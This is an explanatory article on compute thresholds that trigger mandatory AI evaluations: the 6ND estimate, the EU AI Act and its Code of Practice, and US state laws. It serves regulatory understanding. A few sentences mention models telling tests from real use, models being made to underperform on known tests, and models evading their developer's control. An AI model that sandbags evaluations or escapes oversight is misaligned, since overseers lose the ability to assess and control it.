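# Compute and volume thresholds for mandatory AI evaluations, and how they are enforced

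## What is an evaluation threshold, and why would a law use one?

An evaluation threshold is a legal rule that requires an artificial intelligence (AI) model to be tested, or requires its developer (the organisation that trains it) to report on testing, once a measurable quantity passes a set level. The quantity is usually training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, though a law can also use the model's number of users or the developer's revenue. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts, the first compute threshold in force came with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a compute threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations.

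### What an evaluation involves and what it costs

An evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods of testing for the gravest misuses, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. An automated assessment gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and uses a program to score the answers. LAB-Bench, for example, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on reading biological literature, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. In red-teaming, specialists try by hand to get harmful help from the model. An uplift trial compares people who work with the model to people who work without it. Automated tests are easy to repeat and to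 run at scale, but they capture little of the back-and-forth of real misuse. Red-teaming and uplift trials capture more of it but need skilled people.

Even the automated part of an evaluation has become expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that it cost about $40,000 to run nine models through nine sets of tests once for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps). A single run is weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds on one attempt often fails on the next. On one benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured for consistency over eight runs. Running all the tests eight times would cost roughly $320,000, or about $35,000 a model, not including pay for experts such as biologists or security specialists.

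Limiting how much text a model can process saves money on tests but can make the model look less capable than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that a model could process during a task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the budget reached at least 30 million. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest cyber task that the best models complete four times out of five rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

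Hugging Face calls these sums "a rounding error" for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model, but they are not negligible for a university group or a start-up that adapts somebody else's small model. It is also unclear whether "every model" would include the intermediate versions saved during training. The research group EleutherAI published 154 of these for each of the 16 models in its Pythia family, 2,464 in all. Testing every saved version of a small model can cost more than training the model.

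Evaluation expertise is harder to buy than computing time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the science of evaluating frontier systems "not fully mature". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A regulator that demanded a full evaluation of every model would receive thousands of results it had no staff to check, so it has to choose which models to test before it knows what the tests would find.

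### Quantity, line and duty

A threshold makes that choice by rule, and the rule has three parts: a quantity to measure, a cutoff, and a duty that applies above the cutoff. The American order and the European Act set different cutoffs and duties for the same quantity, training compute. The order's general cutoff was 10^26 operations, and developers of models above it had to notify the government and share their red-teaming results. The Act's cutoff is 10^25 operations, and developers of models above it must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The EU's Digital Services Act applies the same structure to user numbers, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose to society.

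It helps to consider the parts separately, because an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others. Someone may think 10^25 is too low but accept compute as the measure, or distrust compute but still want the testing. The parts do constrain each other, though. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, propose that the more crudely a quantity tracks risk, the less burdensome and less final the duty it triggers should be, and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds.

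### Training compute and the standard estimate

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. An Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in that week.

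Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D the number of tokens in the training text. The estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and the factor 6 comes from following one token through the training process:

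1. In the forward pass the model predicts the next token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations.
2. In the backward pass the training program works out how to change the parameters so as to shrink the error. This costs about twice as much, 4N operations, because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, the program must compute gradients (the direction and size of each correction) for the parameters and for the inputs to each layer.
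3. Together the two passes take 6N operations per token, and the training text has D tokens.

The formula's largest omission is part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This part grows with the length of the passages the model reads, but Kaplan and colleagues dropped it because it was small for the models they studied. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on any given token, N counts only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026) follows that convention.

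Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example, since the company published both inputs. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That agrees with Meta's figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Training the model took nearly four times the compute set by the European threshold and a little over a third of that set by the old American one. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B is much smaller, with 8 billion parameters, but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as much text as Meta's model. By the same formula, its training took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, around a sixth of the European threshold.

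### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, give the fullest argument for using training compute to decide who has to test. They start from the correlation between compute and a model's abilities. Researchers measure a language model's error in predicting text as its "loss". Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as compute (C) grows, in proportion to C^-0.05, when the developer divides the compute well between model size and training data. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. The pattern held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. A more able model can do more damage if someone misuses it. More people will also rely on it, so its failures can do more harm.

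Compute also has practical advantages over other signs of danger. It is a single number that is easy to calculate. Developers plan the size of the model and the amount of training text in advance, so they can estimate the total compute before training starts. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft. A cloud company that rents out chips can check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model's design or data. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will, with the same methods, end up with a weaker model. Test scores are easier to manipulate, because a developer can make a model do badly on a known test while keeping the ability the test was meant to reveal.

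Training with more compute costs more money, so a compute threshold also keeps small developers out of scope. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a company that such rules cover, estimated the costs in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed and costing $2 an hour. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, or $7 million. He added 50% for failed runs and faults, which brings the total to about $10 million. The same method gives about $104 million for 10^26 FLOP. These estimates use early 2024 prices, and a fixed threshold gets cheaper to reach as chips improve. For now, the European Commission still describes the developers with the Act's heavier duties as a "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

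A law could measure dangerous capabilities directly and regulate the models that have them, but using those capabilities to trigger testing would be circular, because somebody would have to run the evaluation to learn whether the law required one. Heim and Koessler conclude that a first filter needs a quantity that is easy to measure early on, which rules out capability tests, risk estimates and, before release, the number of users.

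They are equally firm that the filter should not determine by itself which safeguards a developer must keep. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but each link is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, a proxy being an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability then appeared abruptly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a jump that was not visible in the smooth curve for loss. Crossing the threshold should therefore trigger notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the results should determine the safeguards. A few precautions, such as securing the model against theft, can start at the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if the tests show they are not needed.

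*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a sequence in which compute is used first to select the models to examine, and measured capability is then used to decide when safeguards are needed. Direct estimates of risk help to set the capability levels, but they are still too unreliable to decide anything alone. Developers have already added safeguards in response to capability tests without a compute threshold requiring them to. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

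This argument is based on the properties of compute. Heim and Koessler did not measure how often a given threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and it is hard to see how they could have, because there is so little agreement on how to test for danger.

### Two kinds of error, two kinds of proxy

Any threshold based on a crude proxy will cover some harmless models, whose developers then pay for tests that find nothing, and miss some dangerous ones, which are released without a required test. Lowering the threshold means fewer dangerous models are missed but more harmless ones are tested, and raising it has the opposite effect. Only a better proxy, or a second one alongside the first, can reduce both errors at once. The American order, for example, had a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Specialised biological tools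 need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so the general threshold would have missed them.

The harm from misclassifying a model depends on what the law requires of models above the threshold. If it requires a test, the developer of a harmless model loses some money and some weeks. If it imposed a ban, the same mistake would keep a useful product off the market. This is the practical reason for pairing a crude measure with a light duty. A law can also correct individual mistakes, as the AI Act does, by letting a developer show that its model is harmless or letting the regulator add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

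Proxies also differ in which part of a risk they stand for. Hazard is the harm something could do, and exposure is how much people come into contact with it. Training compute is mainly a proxy for hazard, since it indicates what a model may be able to do, while the number of users is a proxy for exposure. The two overlap because capable models attract users, but a company may keep a powerful model unreleased, and millions of people may use a less capable one. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest that regulators could combine compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with user numbers to find the most widely used.

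REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, contains an older rule of the same form. The data that a company must supply on a substance depend on how many tonnes of it the company makes or imports in a year. Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, so a very toxic substance made in small amounts can be exempt from the fuller tests. A compute threshold, by contrast, exempts a model that millions of people use if training it took little computation.

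## When does EU law require an AI model to be tested?

Among general-purpose AI models, the AI Act requires testing only for those it classifies as models "with systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or if the European Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

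Suppose a developer plans to train a dense language model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training will take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula 6 × N × D. If the run lasts 100 days at a steady pace, it passes 10^23 FLOP after about 13 hours and 10^25 on day 56.

### The lower class: 10^23 FLOP

Under the Act, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", which gives a developer nothing to measure. The Commission did not think it feasible to list the tasks, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two indicators that are simple to check. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The example model easily meets both conditions.

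The figure is based on one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The recital treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose, and the Commission took 10^23 FLOP as the typical compute for a model of that size. By the standard formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more text than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because academic groups and non-profits had trained its examples of models below 10^23 only for research, and it did not consider such models representative of what the Act should cover.

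The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, even though it generates text, because it does one narrow task. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines' interpretation.

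A developer whose model crosses 10^23 FLOP does not, for that reason, have to test it for dangerous capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, the developer must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, lies between the two thresholds, so Alibaba is not required to test it on the basis of compute alone.

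These duties apply to developers that place a model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this broadly to include offering a model for download or through a cloud service. It also includes internal use if the developer needs it to provide a service to others or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that adapts someone else's model counts as a provider, the Act's term for a developer, only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

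### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the Act places a model in the upper class if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act treats compute as evidence of these capabilities, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model lacks them.

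This rule combines a relative standard with a fixed number. As the most advanced models improve, a given level of capability stops being exceptional, but the 10^25 threshold does not adjust automatically. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to adjust it when necessary through a delegated act, which changes details of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. In May 2026 the Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* still gave the threshold as 10^25 and described it as "currently under review".

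### Notification and the right to object

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The developer will usually know before the model meets the condition, because developers allocate computing resources for a training run in advance, as Recital 112 notes. On that reasoning, the two weeks for the example model begin when the developer settles on 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, well before day 56. Article 52 does not specify how firm a plan must be before the outcome counts as known, which leaves a company that has not settled its plans some room to notify later.

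When notifying the Commission, the developer may argue that the model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's FAQ, it may also argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. This would be the obvious argument for the example model, which was trained with less than twice the threshold amount, and the developer could support it with benchmark results for its own model and the best available ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject its arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated.

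If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the compute threshold, including the time spent waiting for an answer. Article 52 sets no deadline for that answer, so a developer that puts off testing until it arrives could find that it has been in breach for months. It is safer to start testing before the Commission answers.

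### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the upper class when its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model behind the state of the art can still pose systemic risks through its reach, scalability or scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps. Regulators cannot tell from training compute how many people use a model or what software somebody later builds around it.

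The Commission may designate a model as presenting systemic risks on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission can amend these criteria by delegated act. It may also designate a model that presents systemic risks if the developer failed to give the required notification.

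Challenging a designation is harder than objecting at the notification stage. The developer can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

Designation can cover models that the compute threshold misses, but it is a weaker way to find them. Developers have to notify the Commission about models above 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission or the panel has to notice a model below that threshold itself and gather evidence about its capabilities. The developer may have no test results to offer, because the law has not yet required any. Designation is therefore likely to work best for models that are already popular or that outside researchers have already examined.

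Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Companies that build on a model, and researchers checking whether a developer has met its duties, could then see which models the stricter rules cover.

### What the developer must do

Once a model is in the upper class, Article 55 adds four duties to the documentation and copyright rules:

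- **Evaluation.** The developer must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, another name for red-teaming, and the developer must document the tests.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** It must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at the level of the Union, including their sources, whether they arise from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
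- **Incident reporting.** It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The report must cover possible corrective measures.
- **Cybersecurity.** It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, for example against theft.

The Commission has issued a template for the incident reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty.

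Article 55 leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. It names no benchmark and sets no score at which a model counts as too dangerous to release. It does not require an outside body to run the tests, and the developer does not need the Commission's approval before release. The article refers to "standardised protocols", but these may not yet exist, since the Singapore Consensus of 2026 still describes the science of evaluation as immature. Two developers could therefore comply by running quite different tests, and a regulator would have trouble comparing the results.

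The duties also apply to open-source models. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence, publish its parameters and do not charge for it are exempt from some of the documentation rules, unless the model poses systemic risk. A model cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it, so testing before release is the developer's best chance to find a dangerous capability.

### How the Code of Practice organises the testing

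The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, specifies much of what Article 55 leaves open. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the member states have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third is for developers of models with systemic risk.

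Under the *Safety and Security Chapter*, a signatory first draws up a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document that sets out how the signatory will assess the systemic risks from its models and keep those risks at an acceptable level. The signatory must put the Framework into practice, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office of it.

Every signatory has to assess four risks: that the model helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; that it enables serious cyberattacks; that people lose the ability to direct or shut it down; and that it manipulates people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

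During development, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points they set in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a stage of development. The developer of the example model might test it after every 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would mean three rounds before the end of the run. The developer does the full assessment before the model goes on the EU market. It tests for each risk, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with the criteria for acceptable risk already written into its Framework. If the risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold back the release. It continues to monitor the model after release.

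The Code goes beyond the text of Article 55 by requiring signatories to have the model tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. Signatories are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception may prove important because few people can test for biological or cyber risks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026, included questions about independent external evaluations.

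The developer puts the results in a Model Report, which covers a single model, unlike the Framework, which describes the company's general approach. The report describes the evaluations and safeguards and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs developers to submit both documents through EU SEND, a secure platform. The AI Office can examine the report, but the developer does not have to wait for its consent. For the example model, the AI Office would receive a notification around the start of training, then the Framework, and then a Model Report when the developer brings the model to market.

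A company that does not sign the Code still has to meet Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" (Holistic AI's copy of the provision, *Article 55*), and the Commission assesses whether they are adequate. Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following European harmonised standards would, for the duties they cover. The advantage of signing is mainly practical, because a signatory can follow measures that the Commission has already judged adequate instead of having to argue for its own.

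### Dates, older models and the Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, with fines or otherwise, until 2 August 2026. In the first year, the AI Office worked with developers informally and treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period covers Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, even though its training used nearly four times the threshold amount of compute. The example model used less than half as much compute as Llama, but if its developer releases it in late 2026, Article 55 applies at once. From August 2025 to August 2027, the law therefore requires tests of some new models but not of older ones that may be more capable. This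 discrepancy should shrink as developers replace their older models, though people can keep using an open model like Meta's indefinitely.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The main delay was to the rules for "high-risk AI systems", a category based on how people use AI, for example in recruitment, rather than on training compute. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change Articles 51, 52 or 55, the criteria in Annex XIII, or the dates for general-purpose models, including the grace period.

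The Omnibus changed the legal status of codes of practice. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code for general-purpose models through an implementing act, a binding measure that puts an EU law into effect. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publish its conclusion.

The stated reasons for delaying the high-risk rules were that technical standards were late and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the systems. This helps explain why the rules for general-purpose models kept their dates. Developers of those models already had a finished Code to follow, and their supervisor was the Commission's own AI Office.

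## What do thresholds trigger in the United States and South Korea?

No American law requires developers to test a model because its training compute exceeds a threshold. The nearest equivalents to the EU's Article 55 are laws in California, New York and Illinois that apply above 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. They require large developers to publish and follow their own policies for assessing and managing the gravest risks. From 2028, Illinois will also require an outside auditor to check that developers have done so. South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the European approach because it requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations.

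### Federal thresholds, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110 used its two thresholds, a general one of 10^26 operations and a lower one for biological models, only to decide who had to report. A developer above the relevant threshold had to give the federal government its red-teaming results and details of its training plans and security measures. The order did not set a minimum programme of tests or give any official the power to hold back a release. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, says the figures were meant to be temporary and open to revision after further consultation.

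The order might have led to a testing requirement later. Section 4.4 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to report on the types of model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report had to recommend ways of regulating such models, including "requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails". No such requirement followed before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

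The order also planned rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who used American data centres to train models capable of aiding cyberattacks. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, points out that for these rules the threshold of 10^26 operations applied only to training in a single data centre with very fast internal connections and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A data centre of that size, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. Harned adds that developers were already learning to spread training over several sites, which this definition would have missed.

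A week before the revocation, the outgoing Biden administration published an export control framework known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide when a company needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and the developer of a closed model keeps them private. The framework did not require anyone to test the model. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes its controls on model weights as the first of their kind. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations.

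A third federal instrument that uses compute thresholds, the Treasury Department's rule on American investment in Chinese AI companies, took effect on 2 January 2025 and remained in force after the change of president. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it, the rule prohibits certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. For certain other transactions, involving systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, the investor only has to notify the Treasury. The stricter requirement has the higher threshold, as Heim and Koessler recommend. The rule applies to investors and does not require developers to test their systems.

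### California: one threshold, two very different bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. By Clark's estimate, 10^26 operations cost about $104 million in early 2024, so at first the two conditions would have covered nearly the same models. Because a model had to meet both, cheaper chips would gradually have let developers exceed 10^26 operations without being covered.

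Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to regulating models by size, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that the bill's focus on large models risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". He also said the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings.

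Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. Size was no better a criterion than it had been in 2024, but the duty it triggered was much lighter. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the vetoed bill a "stricter version" of the new law. This fits the argument that a crude measure is easier to defend when little depends on it, but it is only one governor's decision, and other things had changed too. An expert group had reported to him on frontier AI, and Anthropic had endorsed the new bill. Anthropic called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might escape it.

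SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its definitions. A "foundation model" is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to, and a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

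When a developer below the revenue line releases a frontier model, it must publish a report, which requires no testing. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must also report serious incidents and must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

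A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a "frontier AI framework". This document describes, among other things, how the developer:

- decides which capabilities would make a model catastrophically dangerous, and assesses whether a model has them
- applies safeguards on the basis of those assessments
- reviews the assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
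- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- protects unreleased weights from theft

When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including models it has not released.

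"Catastrophic risk" is narrower than the EU's systemic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition leaves out large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, which signatories of the European Code must assess.

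### What "follow your own policy" amounts to

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, this takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so SB 53 applies in full. If the company's framework promises an uplift trial on biological weapons before every release, releasing the model without one would break the law, because SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework. The company must also publish a summary of the trial's result.

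If a company's framework does not commit it to an uplift trial, SB 53 does not require one. The law specifies no particular test and no minimum number of tests, and it lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This wording appears to allow a company to drop a promised trial, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later, provided it misleads nobody in the meantime, though public embarrassment may discourage this.

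Article 55 of the AI Act also lets developers choose most of their tests, but it requires the tests to reflect the state of the art, so a European regulator can argue that a developer's tests were too weak. California can argue that a developer broke its promise or described its work misleadingly, but it has much less basis for arguing that the promise was inadequate.

The higher threshold also leaves out models that the AI Act covers. The example model from the previous section, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B are both subject to the European presumption but not to SB 53. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used the Californian threshold to identify countries with a frontier developer. On outside estimates of training compute up to July 2026, neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had reached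 that threshold, though Mistral has signed the European Code.

Specialised biological models are a more worrying omission. The revoked executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for them, and SB 53 has none. A protein-design tool will usually be trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and it may not count as a foundation model if it does only one kind of task. The legislature did acknowledge more generally in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

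### New York adopts the Californian model

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a different definition of the models it covered. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, the same conditions as in SB 1047. The bill also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of a model that met both conditions, a technique called distillation.

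Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's definitions almost word for word, which removes the original's cost condition and distillation clause. According to MultiState, it also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections from earlier drafts.

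The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes much the same duties as California's SB 53. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California asks how the developer "approaches" it. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models.

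New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the Act. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would serve safety and transparency. For instance, it could require developers to send it their frameworks. New York's law is easier to strengthen than California's because the office can add such requirements without new legislation. However, the Act does not mention a power to prescribe tests, and a developer would probably challenge a rule that prescribed them.

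### Illinois adds an outside check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on "the same core regulatory template". Like the first two, it sets thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires the same kind of framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later.

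The annual audit is new. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has anything like it. Under the text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must retain an independent third party every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The process runs as follows:

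1. **Choosing the auditor.** The auditor must have experience of working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.
2. **Access.** The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.
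3. **The report.** The auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report also sets out the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.
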